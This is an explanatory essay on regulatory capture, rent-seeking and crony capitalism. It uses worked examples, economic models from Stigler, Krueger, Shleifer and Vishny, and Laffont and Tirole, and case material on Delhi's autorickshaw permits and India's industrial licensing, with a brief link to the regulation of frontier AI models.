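# Crony Capitalism and Regulatory Capture in Developing Economies: What the Evidence Says about Regulating AI

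## What capture and crony capitalism mean

Crony capitalism is an economic system in which profits depend heavily on personal or political ties to those in power. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation consistently serves the regulated firms at the public's expense. American scholars were writing about capture in railway regulation by the 1950s. The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for the idea in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Interest in crony capitalism grew after the East Asian economic collapse of 1997, which many observers blamed on favouritism.

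### Ten taxi permits

Suppose a town lets only ten taxis operate. If anyone could drive one, a driver would clear perhaps $20,000 a year. The limit raises fares, so each permit holder clears $30,000. The extra $10,000 is a rent, which is income above what a person or firm would earn in open competition. Passengers pay this rent, and the people who would have driven an eleventh or twelfth cab also lose because they now do work that pays less. Each passenger loses too little to fight the limit, while each permit holder would lose a third of their income without it.

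If permit holders may sell their permits, they can collect the rent as a lump sum. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $10,000 a year forever is worth $100,000, so a newcomer will pay about that much for a permit. The newcomer then earns only an ordinary living, because the gain went to the seller. But the newcomer will still fight any plan to issue more permits, since it would wipe out the $100,000. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Holcombe (2012), in *Crony Capitalism*, uses it to explain why American farmers defend the country's limits on sugar imports long after the original reason for them disappeared.

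Something similar happened in Delhi, where India's Supreme Court froze the number of autorickshaws in December 1997 to limit pollution. By January 2010 a new vehicle with its permit cost about 450,000 rupees, against 125,000 in the showroom, according to *Review of existing cap on the number of three-wheelers in Delhi* (2010) by EPCA, the environmental authority that advised the court. The permit therefore made up nearly three quarters of the price. Harding (2011), writing on the Indian blog Kafila, reported that the black-market price of a permit fell from 650,000 rupees to 250,000 as soon as the court announced new ones. Black-market prices are rough, but a fall of that size suggests that buyers had been paying for scarcity.

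The drivers did not get most of this money. The city had intended each permit for someone who would drive the vehicle himself. Then the court ordered a switch to natural gas, which required a new vehicle costing about 100,000 rupees, and banks were reluctant to lend. Many owners sold out to financiers, who rented the vehicles back to drivers by the day. The Delhi Transport Department's *Report of Expert Committee on the Matter of Auto-Rickshaws Fare Revision* describes how, with new entry closed, the financiers held the bargaining power. Harding adds that when the city raised the official fare, the financiers raised the rent.

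However, EPCA did not accuse the financiers of arranging the freeze, which a court had imposed to reduce air pollution. A rent can exist, and go to the wrong people, without regulatory capture.

### Who makes the first move

Rent-seeking means spending money or effort to obtain a rent instead of producing something. In the taxi town, a driver might spend a month courting councillors, or the ten permit holders might pay a lawyer to argue against an eleventh permit. The firm takes the initiative, and its methods may be legal. The effort is wasted whether or not it succeeds. Ten permits yield $100,000 a year in rent, and contenders may use up much of that sum competing for it.

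Regulatory capture begins when such efforts succeed repeatedly. The taxi office turns down every new applicant on the holders' advice, or passes the holders' cabs at inspection despite worn brakes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply the term only when the office repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and the industry has deliberately caused this through its own actions.

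In state capture, the captors shape the rules themselves. For example, the taxi owners get the council to write the ten-permit ceiling into law, or the mayor's family buys the taxis and the mayor writes the law for them. According to *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023), the economists who introduced the term were contrasting influence over how laws are made with corruption in how they are applied. They had in mind business magnates in the former Soviet bloc who bought influence from outside the state. Later cases, above all South Africa under President Jacob Zuma, showed that this view was too narrow. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025) allows for captors inside the state, outside it, or both.

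In extortion, state officials take the initiative, using their power to block or punish firms to extract money or obedience from them. A clerk, for example, holds up a valid application until the driver pays. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann (2024) recalls arriving in newly independent Ukraine to open the World Bank's office. A senior official at the Ministry of Real Estate would not provide premises until he was promised tens of thousands of dollars, payable into a private account in Vienna. Kaufmann needed only office space and had asked for no favour. In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) call the general version the "tollbooth" view of regulation, in which politicians create requirements so that they can charge firms for getting past them.

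A bribe can look like either capture or extortion, and researchers draw the lines differently. *Regulatory Capture* (Hempling 2014) classes bribes and threats as corruption rather than capture. The original definition of state capture, by contrast, required private payments to officials. Whether the firm or the official is in control still matters for remedies. Keeping inspectors at a distance from industry helps against capture, but it does little for a driver from whom a clerk demands a bribe.

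Under crony capitalism these dealings become the normal way to do business. Haber's *The Political Economy of Crony Capitalism* lists the usual favours: cheap loans from banks the government controls, monopolies, tariffs against foreign rivals, and scarce import licences. It also offers a reason why rulers grant them. Any government strong enough to protect property is strong enough to seize it, so investors hold back unless something restrains the ruler, as courts and legislatures can. Where these are weak, a ruler can instead let a few investors earn rents and give his own relatives a share, as President Suharto did in Indonesia, so that seizing the firms would hurt his family. Investment follows, but the guarantee lasts only as long as the ruler, so favoured firms want high returns quickly.

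Haber's account is hard to reconcile with that of Holcombe, who argues that big government causes cronyism and that more regulation can only make it worse. Haber blames government without checks, whatever its size. Holcombe would therefore oppose any new licence, while Haber's reasoning suggests asking who can overrule the official who grants it.

### Why license and inspect at all

The public-interest case for regulation, which Djankov and colleagues trace to the economist Arthur Pigou, rests mainly on hidden danger and harm to third parties. In this view, the state screens sellers because buyers cannot, and restrains pollution because the harm falls on people other than the polluter. A taxi with bad brakes, for example, endangers passengers who cannot see the fault and pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Carpenter and Moss point to safer food, protected bank deposits, cleaner air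 and water, and fewer road hazards as cases where regulation has addressed real problems.

A cap on numbers inherently creates rent, even when there is a good reason for it, while a brake test that any sound car can pass creates little. EPCA thought the Delhi freeze had played a critical role in controlling pollution, but by 2010 the growth in private vehicles had become the larger problem, and EPCA recommended lifting the freeze. By then, the freeze had given a group of financiers a stake in keeping it.

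A regulation can also be worth having despite capture. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* expresses this as an inequality. Let B be the benefit of a rule, K its cost and C the loss due to capture. Setting aside any minimum margin the public might want, the rule is worth having while B − K − C is above zero. Suppose brake tests in the taxi town would prevent $500,000 of injuries a year and cost $200,000. If inspectors pass the cabs of the mayor's cousin without testing them and $100,000 of injuries follow, the town is still $200,000 better off with the tests. This is weak capture, and it calls for better inspectors. If the favours lead to $400,000 of injuries, the town loses $100,000 a year by testing. This is strong capture, and the town should scrap or rebuild the system.

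Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. But their evidence comes mostly from American agencies scrutinized by courts, legislators and a free press, so it is a weak guide to countries without that scrutiny.

Moss and Carpenter also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get regulation weakened or removed, so a lax regulator may also be a captured one. The ten taxi owners, for example, might leave the limit on permits alone and lobby to abolish the brake test. Moss and Carpenter believe this kind of pressure is now probably more common than pressure for barriers against competitors, at least in the United States.

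### Entry, inspection and the writing of rules

Officials can help or hurt a firm at three points, and most of the evidence on capture concerns one of them.

Permission to enter a market is the most valuable favour a government can grant. A licence allows a firm to do what it otherwise may not, such as enter a market, import, build or release a product. Haber notes that where manufacturers need a licence to import an essential input, a government can turn a competitive industry into a monopoly just by choosing who gets the licence. This favour does not appear as a subsidy in any budget.

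Favouritism in inspection is less visible. Officials can help a favoured firm by not inspecting it or by inspecting its rivals every week. Fiebelkorn (2019), in *State Capture Analysis*, a World Bank guide to measuring state capture, lists customs officers who undervalue the imports of connected firms (those that a ruler, politician or official owns, runs or has close ties to) and tax offices that seldom audit these firms' refunds. When officials fail to enforce safety rules, people can die. Retired South Korean officials commonly took senior jobs in the shipping industry, and Saunders and Malone report that some observers counted this among the causes of the regulatory failures behind the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster.

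The people who write rules decide what other officials have to enforce. Indonesia requires coal companies to sell part of their output at home at a set price, to protect the electricity supply. Saunders and Malone report that the state set penalties that make the rule easy to break, and that researchers have named capture by the coal industry as a possible reason.

At all three points, how far officials can do favours depends on their discretion, meaning their freedom to decide a case without being bound by a published rule. Fiebelkorn therefore advises analysts to study practice as well as the law, because officials may ignore a privilege that exists on paper or grant one that no law mentions.

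### Poor countries, rich countries

Researchers study developing economies partly because officials there often have wide discretion, so the favours are larger and easier to detect. Some rulers have also fallen suddenly and left records behind. After Tunisia's revolution, the new authorities confiscated 220 firms belonging to President Ben Ali's family. Economists could then use tax data to compare those firms with the rest of the economy, as Kaufmann recounts. Some regulators have also let researchers assign new inspection methods at random, which is the clearest way to learn what a method does.

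Rich countries are also vulnerable to state capture. Kaufmann's index of state capture covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, and in his summary of the results, high-income countries look worse on capture than on ordinary corruption. The gap is especially wide for the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary. The index should be read with some caution because it relies on proxies such as inequality and the state of the courts, so it measures the conditions in which capture thrives as much as capture itself. But Kaufmann is right that captors can make their advantages legal, and a measure that counts bribes will miss those advantages.

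### What it takes to show capture

Accusations of capture are cheap. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners always finds some. To get beyond this, Carpenter and Moss ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong, from which the rule or decision departs
- a benefit to the firm or industry from that departure
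- action by the firm or industry, with intent, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Delhi's autorickshaw permits meet the second condition easily. The first is arguable, at least for the later years. On the third there is nothing.

Some famous claims of capture also lack evidence of industry pressure. Historians long treated the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of pressure from the stations. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

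Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, since firms rarely record their intentions. Fiebelkorn proposes an approach that is more workable for economists with data on thousands of firms. They establish which firms have connections, identify the mechanism that favours them, and check whether those firms perform differently. This can reveal a pattern that no single case would, but it gives weaker evidence of intent and of whether the public lost. Fiebelkorn cites South Korea in the 1960s as a country where close ties between politicians and business did not end in stagnation.

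The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. That is sensible when an agency drifts from its mandate, but not under state capture, where firms may have bought the statute itself. In such countries researchers have to measure harm more directly, in prices, pollution or deaths.

The question now arises for artificial intelligence because governments, including the United States, have begun to set conditions on frontier models (general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced in existence) and on the chips that run them. A few large companies build these models and know more about them than any official does, so regulators rely on information from the firms they are supposed to restrain.

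The evidence on capture comes in several kinds, each good for a different part of the argument:

- Formal models can explain why a licence would attract favoured firms, and under what assumptions, but not how often it happens.
- Inquiries and court cases can show who asked whom for what. They come closest to proving intent, though mostly for schemes that went wrong or rulers who lost power.
- Company records can put a figure on the benefit. They include event studies, which infer what something is worth to a firm from how its share price moves when news arrives. They are less good at revealing which favour produced the gain.
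- Safety records can show harm to the public, if researchers can separate lax oversight from the other reasons why people fall ill or die at work.
- Field experiments give the firmest evidence of cause, because chance decides which firms get the new kind of inspector. They work for inspectors and auditors. Nobody can randomise a president.
- Comparisons between countries can show whether a pattern holds widely, but they struggle with cause. Djankov and colleagues concede that a defender of heavy regulation could call it a response to worse market failures, with corruption as an unintended side effect.

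## Theory: why licences attract favoured firms

People competing for the taxi town's permits may use up much of the rent trying to win it. Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* works out the cost of such competition for import licences.

### The contest for import licences

Firms compete in whatever way the licensing system rewards. In India, officials gave factories import licences in proportion to their capacity, so an owner could gain by buying more machines even when existing ones stood idle. Where officials shared out licences among all the importers who applied, people set up import businesses too small to be efficient. Both responses were legal. Where officials decided case by case, firms also spent money on influence. They travelled to the capital or moved there, paid bribes, hired officials' relatives and gave officials jobs when they retired.

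Economists used to treat a bribe as a transfer, in which the official gains what the firm loses. Anne Krueger was taught this in graduate school, but in a 2024 interview quoted in Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, she explained that this view leaves out the time and resources people spend competing for the money once they know it is there. If officials live well on bribes, more people will stay in education to qualify for government jobs, and some will go without work while they try to get one.

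Her model has two occupations, farming and importing. Suppose a farm worker produces 100 a year. A quota allows 100 shipments of imports, each shipment takes one trader a year to handle, and each sells for 300 more than it cost abroad. If nobody competed for the quota, 100 traders would earn 300 each, which is 200 more than they could earn on a farm, and the total rent would be 20,000.

But Krueger assumes that anyone may try for a licence and that people care only about their average earnings. Farm workers therefore leave to try their luck until the average income of everyone in the import trade, with or without a licence, has dropped to 100. That happens when 300 people share the 30,000. Two hundred of them handle no imports at all. On the farms they would have grown food worth 20,000, which is exactly the rent. (The example holds wages and prices still. If each worker who returns to the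 land adds a little less than the one before, the rent somewhat overstates the loss.)

A tariff that cut imports by the same amount would do less damage, because the government would collect the 20,000 and nobody would compete for it. Krueger also shows that giving every licence to a single importer would generally leave the country richer than an open contest would, since the 200 people would go back to farming. Governments that ration imports therefore have to choose between favouring one firm and losing what people would have produced if they weren't competing for licences.

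Under crony capitalism, governments give licences to favoured people. If everybody knows that the president's son will get the licence, few others apply. The son still earns the same rent, and consumers still pay it. Competition may also shift to an earlier stage, as people try to get close to the president. A low level of visible rent-seeking is therefore poor evidence that a licensing system is clean.

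The model predicts that if licences are allocated according to capacity, industries with larger rents should have more idle machinery. Within an industry, the most efficient firms should have the most idle machinery, because they gain most from each extra licence.

### How large the rents were

Krueger estimated the rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up about 70 percent of the total. An official committee on corruption had said these licences were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value, but she cautiously used 75 percent of the value of imports. The rest came mainly from goods whose price or distribution the state controlled, such as steel and cement. She left out industrial investment licences because she had no sound basis for estimating their rents.

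Her data for Turkey were better and covered goods that made up about 10 percent of the country's imports in 1968. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Allowing wholesalers a normal markup of 50 percent left 1,404 million as the value of the licences, or about 2.6 times what the goods had cost on arrival. Since imports came to 6 percent of national income, the rents from import licences were about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP). If wholesalers needed a markup of 100 percent to cover their costs, the estimate falls to about 7.5 percent.

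Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, estimated rents at 30 to 45 percent of GNP, using data for 1980–81. This is four to six times Krueger's figure for India, but rents did not necessarily grow that much in sixteen years. Mohammad and Whalley used a much broader measure, which included controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as on foreign trade.

All of these figures measure rents. They equal the waste only if competition for the rents uses up their whole value, which Mohammad and Whalley assume as an approximation. According to the entry on rent-seeking in Econlib's encyclopedia, Krueger did not estimate what share was used up, and Tullock, who had the idea before she did, tentatively believed that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large. Rents worth 7 or 15 percent of a country's income are still reason enough to expect competition for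 them, even if nobody knows how much is spent on it.

### Why small groups beat large ones

A tariff protects every domestic producer, even those that did not lobby for it, so each firm is tempted to let others do the lobbying. An import licence benefits only the firm that gets it. Econlib's biography of Krueger uses this difference to explain why firms would spend a larger share of the prize competing for licences, the case she studied, than for tariffs, the case Tullock studied. The difference may also explain why individual firms with connections seek licences, while trade associations lobby for tariffs.

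The central argument of *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler 1971) is that the public faces the same temptation on a much larger scale. Stigler's example is the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. For most people, learning about the policy and voting on it would have taken more time and trouble than the possible saving was worth. A vote also covers every issue at once, so a citizen cannot use it to object to oil quotas alone. Oil companies had fortunes at stake, so they had strong reason to follow the policy closely.

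Politicians need money and votes, and a concentrated industry can supply both. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, write that firms offer campaign contributions, help with fund-raising, jobs for party members, and contracts for businesses that politicians own, such as law firms. In return, an industry may ask for subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, or fixed prices.

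Stigler asked why the oil industry did not seek a cash subsidy, since $2.5 billion from the treasury would have served it just as well. He answered that refiners would have had to share the subsidy with every new firm it attracted, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gain for existing firms. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and interstate trucking, where the number of licensed carriers had fallen steadily although freight had grown immensely.

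Stigler did not think an industry gets everything it wants. Small firms, for instance, have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent.

Stigler's statistical tests are less convincing than his theory. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits on trucks. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where highways were better, and where trains competed less with trucks because the average rail haul was longer. Stigler attributed this pattern to the influence of farmers and railways. Carrigan and Coglianese report Carpenter's objection that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. A government that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same limits. Stigler's other test,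 on the licensing of occupations such as dentists and embalmers, gave results that he called "not robust".

Later events also counted against the theory. Within a few years the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and adopted environmental rules that industry had fought. By then the economist Sam Peltzman had amended Stigler's account, arguing that a regulator seeks support from consumers as well as industry and gives neither side all it wants. This is more plausible, and it makes the outcome depend on whether the losers can organise. Where the press is weak and elections are a formality, they mostly cannot. Stigler's reasoning about voters who do not bother to object applies even more strongly to people who would be punished for objecting.

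If the theory is right, limits on entry should be most common where a few firms stand to gain a lot and the losses are spread thinly over many people. These limits should be looser where another organised group, such as Stigler's farmers, wants the market open.

### One toll or several

In Stigler's theory, firms seek favours from the state. Officials can also extort firms, and Shleifer and Vishny (1993) asked how a government's organisation affects the damage. They concluded that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies.

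Suppose the number of firms that want a permit is 100 minus the total bribe each firm must pay, so 70 firms apply when the bribe is 30. Officials can issue as many permits as they like at no cost to themselves, and nobody punishes them for taking bribes. They charge every firm the same amount.

If one official controls the permit, he looks for the price that brings in the most. He collects 2,400 whether he sells 60 permits at 40 or 40 permits at 60. He collects the most, 2,500, by selling 50 permits at 50.

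Now suppose that each firm needs approval from two offices, say fire safety and trade. If the two officials cooperated, they would charge 25 each, still issue 50 permits, and collect 1,250 apiece. But either can collect more by raising his charge alone. If the fire official raises his to 37.5, the number of applicants falls to 37.5 and he collects about 1,406, while his colleague's income falls to about 938. The fire official gains because his colleague bears much of the loss from having fewer applicants. The trade official has the same incentive, and the two settle at 33.3 each, where neither can gain by changing his charge alone. Firms now pay 66.7 in total, and the officials issue only 33.3 permits.

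| Independent officials | Bribe to each | Total bribe per firm | Permits issued | Officials' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |

With three officials, firms pay more, fewer of them get into business, and the officials collect less in total. A ruling family that collects a single toll may therefore do less harm to business than several officials who each collect their own.

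Bribes fall if firms can choose between offices, because two officials who could issue the same permit would undercut each other until the bribe was close to zero. This remedy suits a permit that only raises money, but it is dangerous for a brake test, because owners of unsafe cabs would go to whichever office passed them.

The example treats all firms alike, but it extends easily to favoured ones. Suppose the official has a cousin among the 100 applicants and lets him through free. The cousin avoids the bribe and faces fewer rivals, because the bribe has kept half of them out. With three officials, the bribes keep out three quarters. A firm with connections can therefore gain from obstacles that hurt everyone else, and it has no reason to want them removed.

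Shleifer and Vishny also argued that corruption is much more costly than taxation because it must be kept secret. A tax collector can deal openly with anyone, but an official who takes bribes needs partners who will keep quiet, and a relative or an old associate is safer than a stranger with a better product. The official will also prefer purchases whose proper price is hard to check.

Each additional independent approval should raise the total firms pay and reduce the number that enter. A test of this prediction would have to separate the effect of bribery from that of delay alone, since a second office slows approval even when no official takes bribes.

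### What keeps an inspector honest

An inspector often knows things the government does not, and a firm may pay for the inspector's silence. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models this with a firm, an agency that investigates it, and a legislature that sets the terms for both. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and a low-cost firm earns a rent if the legislature remains unsure. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low, which it can hide but cannot forge. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must make the reward for reporting worth more to the agency than the largest bribe the firm would offer.

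The same condition applies to an ordinary inspection. Suppose a factory has a violation that would cost 1,000 to fix, so it would pay up to 1,000 to keep the inspector quiet. Part of a bribe's value is lost because both sides risk prosecution and because a holiday or a dinner is worth less to the inspector than it costs the factory. If 60 percent of the value remains, the inspector can receive at most 600, so the reward for reporting the violation must exceed 600.

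Laffont and Tirole's model has no second inspection, but it is easy to add one. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone re-checks the factory and fines the inspector 4,000 for having kept silent, silence costs him 400 on average. The bribe is then worth 200 to him, and a reward just above 200 is enough. In general, if S is what the firm saves, k the share of a bribe that reaches the inspector, p the chance of a re-check and F the inspector's penalty, the reward R must satisfy:

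R > kS − pF

The fine does more when the inspector pays it than when the factory does. If the factory faced the same 4,000 fine, it would offer at most 600 for silence, of which 360 would reach the inspector, so his reward would have to exceed 360. A fine on the inspector reaches him in full, while a fine on the factory reduces a bribe that he would only partly receive.

The bribe need not be cash. Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon in the United States and hopes of a later job with the firm were much more common. Their list of bribes also included friendship, campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. De Chiara and Schwarz (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may prefer to offer jobs. Hiring is public, so serving regulators can see that the firm rewards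 those who favour it, and nobody has to make an explicit deal. A job offer is also usually legal. In the factory example, if 90 percent of the job's value reached the inspector and no re-check could punish him for accepting it, the reward would have to exceed 900.

Governments can also reduce what a firm stands to gain from capture, which Laffont and Tirole consider the main response to the threat. A legislature worried about collusion will pay a monopoly something closer to its actual costs, so that the firm has less to hide, but this also gives the firm less reason to cut those costs. The threat of capture therefore harms society even when no bribe changes hands, because it leads governments to adopt clumsy rules to make bribery less worthwhile.

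The model also differs from Stigler on what makes a group powerful. The agency's power lies in withholding information, so it can do most for groups that benefit when the legislature is uninformed. In one version, a firm's output causes pollution, and environmentalists want it to produce less. An uninformed legislature orders less output, so both the firm and the environmentalists gain from the agency's silence, and their pressures on it add up. The firm's rent can even be larger when the environmentalists are better organised. This result depends on the government being unable to shut the firm down.

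Two of the model's assumptions fit poorly with countries where capture is worst. The first is that the legislature wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. If the captor is the president, nobody at the top wants to reward inspectors for honesty, so a better reward scheme will change little. The second is that inspectors cannot fabricate evidence. If they can, a large reward for reporting violations lets them threaten honest firms, which may pay them to stay quiet. A remedy for capture can therefore make extortion worse, unless firms can appeal to someone who will look at the evidence.

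Shleifer and Vishny's warning about extra officials applies less to the re-check, because an official who can only report on the first inspector has much less to sell the factory than one who can block it and demand a bribe for a permit. The second official could still take a bribe from the first inspector to keep quiet.

### Predictions for the evidence

Capture should be more likely where rents are larger. If the factory's violation costs 10,000 to fix, the inspector's reward has to exceed 6,000, and few governments raise rewards as rents grow. Connected firms should therefore cluster in industries where licences are scarce and valuable. Finding them there does not prove that the licences attracted them, because the firms may have made the licences scarce themselves. The best evidence comes from cases where the value of a licence changed for reasons the firms did not influence. Some economists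 argue that a state can use large rents to speed up growth.

More discretion should also make capture more likely. Auctions, by comparison, leave officials little to decide and pass much of the rent to the treasury. But this depends on the auction's rules, and whoever writes them could still favour particular firms.

Under the inspection formula, if closing the records cuts the chance of a re-check from 10 percent to 2 percent, the reward needed to keep the inspector honest rises from 200 to 520. Opening the records should therefore reduce favours even if inspectors' pay stays the same, provided that someone reads the records and can impose the penalty.

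The case for expecting capture is strongest when the inspected firm pays the inspector. For example, a private auditor may earn 500 a year from a factory and expect to lose the contract if he reports a violation. Even if the factory offers no bribe, he loses money by reporting it unless his reward for honesty exceeds 500. If the factory offers a bribe of 600 and nobody re-checks his report, the reward would have to exceed 1,100. An experiment in India tested this prediction directly by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

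## India's industrial licences

Krueger's estimate of India's rents left out the licences that firms needed to build factories. India required these licences for four decades. One stated purpose of the system was to prevent monopoly, but official inquiries that examined its files in the 1960s found that some of the country's largest firms were using it to secure their position.

### What the law required

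The Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951 came into force on 8 May 1952 and put a list of industries under central government control. It covered factories with at least 50 workers if they used power and at least 100 if they did not. Owners of existing factories had to register them. Under section 11, anyone except the central government needed a licence to start a new undertaking, and the government could attach conditions about location and minimum size. Mehta (1969), in *Industrial Licensing*, notes that a firm also needed permission to make a new article, to expand substantially or to move. Officials counted any addition of more than 10 percent to licensed capacity as substantial, until the government raised the limit to 25 percent in 1966.

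In July 1966 the Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans, asked R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, to review the licensing system. Hazari (1966), in *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, lists the aims officials gave him. Licensing was supposed to steer investment towards the plan's targets, prevent monopoly and the concentration of wealth, protect small industry, bring in new entrepreneurs, spread factories across the regions, and encourage modern plants of efficient size. From 1957 officials also used it to keep investment within the foreign currency available for importing machinery.

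These aims often conflict. An established company may build an efficient plant sooner, while a newcomer does more to reduce concentration. According to Hazari, the Planning Commission never gave clear instructions on how to reconcile the aims, so officials had wide discretion over which to put first in each case.

### The path of an application

From 1962 the Ministry of Industry kept three lists of industries, which it could change every six months. It granted licences for industries on the free list without consulting the Licensing Committee, the official body that examined applications. It refused applications for industries on the rejection list, on the ground that the country had enough capacity. Industries on the merit list went through a longer process:

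1. The applicant filed a proposal with rough estimates of the investment and of the machinery to be imported.
2. The Licensing Committee approved, rejected or deferred it. Some proposals came back several times.
3. From 1964 a successful applicant first received a letter of intent, valid for a fixed period, and got the licence after settling various preliminaries.
4. If the project needed foreign machinery, the Capital Goods Committee had to approve the foreign currency.
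5. The applicant then had to obtain finance, power, land and materials, none of which the licence guaranteed.

Hazari compared licences to "formal passports" that firms had to show to one authority after another. On 1 January 1964 the Capital Goods Committee had 251 proposals that had been waiting for more than a year, including 182 that had waited for more than two. Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts that requiring a series of approvals like this will multiply bribes, but Hazari's data cover only the delay.

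Some rules favoured large firms without anyone intending it. For more than five years before Hazari wrote, the government had let private firms import machinery only if foreign credit or investment paid for it, so a firm with a foreign partner had an advantage whatever the merits of its project. Foreign manufacturers shut out of the Indian market by tariffs and import restrictions looked for big Indian companies to work with, according to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Monopolies Inquiry Commission*, a summary of an official inquiry that reported in 1965. Large firms also found it easier to raise capital, because lenders saw them as safer.

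### What Hazari found in the files

The Licensing Committee approved most applications. The India Forum's *The Political Necessity of the Licence-Permit Raj* reports that officials granted 1,142 of the 1,440 applications made between 1951 and 1955. Between 1964 and June 1966, the committee approved an average of 457 out of 653 applications a year.

Big business in India was organised in "houses", groups of companies under common control, often by one family. In his final report (1967), Hazari counted 28 Indian houses that had each applied to invest more than 100 million rupees since 1959. They made 21 percent of all applications and received 21 percent of all approvals, so the committee approved their proposals about as often as other applicants'. But their projects were larger, and they obtained 38 percent of the approved investment.

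The interim report, which covers a wider set of large and medium-sized groups, including foreign ones, gives their share of private investment at both stages:

| Period | Share of investment applied for | Share of investment approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| 1960 | 43.2% | 49.4% |
| 1964 to June 1966 | 47.2% | 49.8% |

In 1959 these groups did much better than their applications alone would explain, either because officials favoured them or because their proposals were stronger. By the mid-1960s most of this advantage had gone, but they still held about half of approved investment because they were asking for more. (Many applications gave no investment figure, so the percentages are approximate.)

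The Birla family's business group, India's second-largest with more than 300 companies, was the most persistent applicant. Hazari counted 938 Birla applications between 1957 and June 1966, some of them more than once because the committee had reconsidered them. They covered nearly every industrial product that India could make, apart from basic steel and electric power. The committee approved 375 of them.

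Hazari found no sign that 209 of those 375 had obtained the foreign currency they needed. He guessed, "in a rash mood", that the Birlas did not follow up about half of their licences. That share is probably too high. The Capital Goods Committee had approved 119 other Birla proposals that did not appear in the licensing papers, so the two sets of records did not match well. About 80 of the 209 dated from 1964 or 1965, and some of these may still have been waiting, since this stage often took more than a year.

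### How an unused licence keeps rivals out

An unused licence was valuable because officials compared the plan's target with licensed capacity, built or not. Suppose the plan calls for 100 units of capacity in some chemical. The committee usually licensed 10 to 25 percent more than the target, so it issues six licences for 20 units each. One house obtains three of them through different companies and builds one plant, while three other firms build theirs. The country now has 80 units of capacity, but 120 are licensed, so the ministry puts the chemical on the rejection list and turns away a seventh firm that would have built a plant. The house can build its other two plants whenever it suits, and until then it sells in a market short of the chemical.

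The rule on new articles also shut out competitors that already had suitable equipment. A large engineering firm might have been able to make the chemical with its existing machines, but it needed a licence for each new article even if making it required no investment. Officials could refuse this licence too on the grounds that licensed capacity was sufficient. Applications that the committee had rejected or deferred also stayed on the waiting list ahead of newer ones, so firms had reason to apply early and often.

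A firm with hardly any assets could hold a place in an industry, unlike the factory owners who bought idle machines to qualify for import licences. Hazari found that Manjushree Industries, a Birla company with share capital of 5,000 rupees and almost no assets, held licences or letters of intent for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. Another Birla company, Bikaner Commercial, obtained a licence to make industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the licence to a tea company under the same management.

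Hazari concluded that a few influential groups were deliberately trying to foreclose capacity by filing several applications for the same product. He was less sure how well it worked. He calls it "an open question" whether the Birla applications kept others out, but two paragraphs later he writes that they enabled the Birlas to foreclose the market. Settling the question would have required finding the firms that officials had refused and learning what they would have built.

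### The Dutt Committee

By March 1969 the government had appointed four committees to examine licensing, as a member pointed out in a parliamentary debate (1969). The last, under Subimal Dutt, the Central Vigilance Commissioner, reported that year on the previous decade, and its conclusions were milder than its reputation suggests.

*An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969) is a newspaper article that reports many of the committee's figures. The Forum of Free Enterprise, which campaigned for private business, reprinted it as a pamphlet, but its main point rests on the committee's own conclusion that large industry as a whole did not get a disproportionate share of licences "in any significant sense of the term". The 73 large business houses held 23.8 percent of all licences. They had used 69 percent of their licences, compared with 65 percent for ordinary companies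 and 87 percent for large companies that belonged to no house. The committee blamed three houses for much of the large sector's poor record. It also accepted that an unused licence does not by itself prove an attempt to keep rivals out. It looked for products where officials had issued few licences and refused other applicants, and where little had been built, but found only a few such products.

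The large houses' share of licences understates their size, because a licence for a steel mill counts the same as one for a workshop. According to the article, numbers of licences are misleading unless one knows the capacity behind them. Hazari's investment figures are the better guide, and they show a much larger share for the houses. The committee also compared firms' purchases of imported machinery with their paid-up capital. The ratio was 79 percent for the houses and 42 percent for other companies. But the capital figures dated from 1958–59, so the ratio would be overstated for houses that had since raised new capital.

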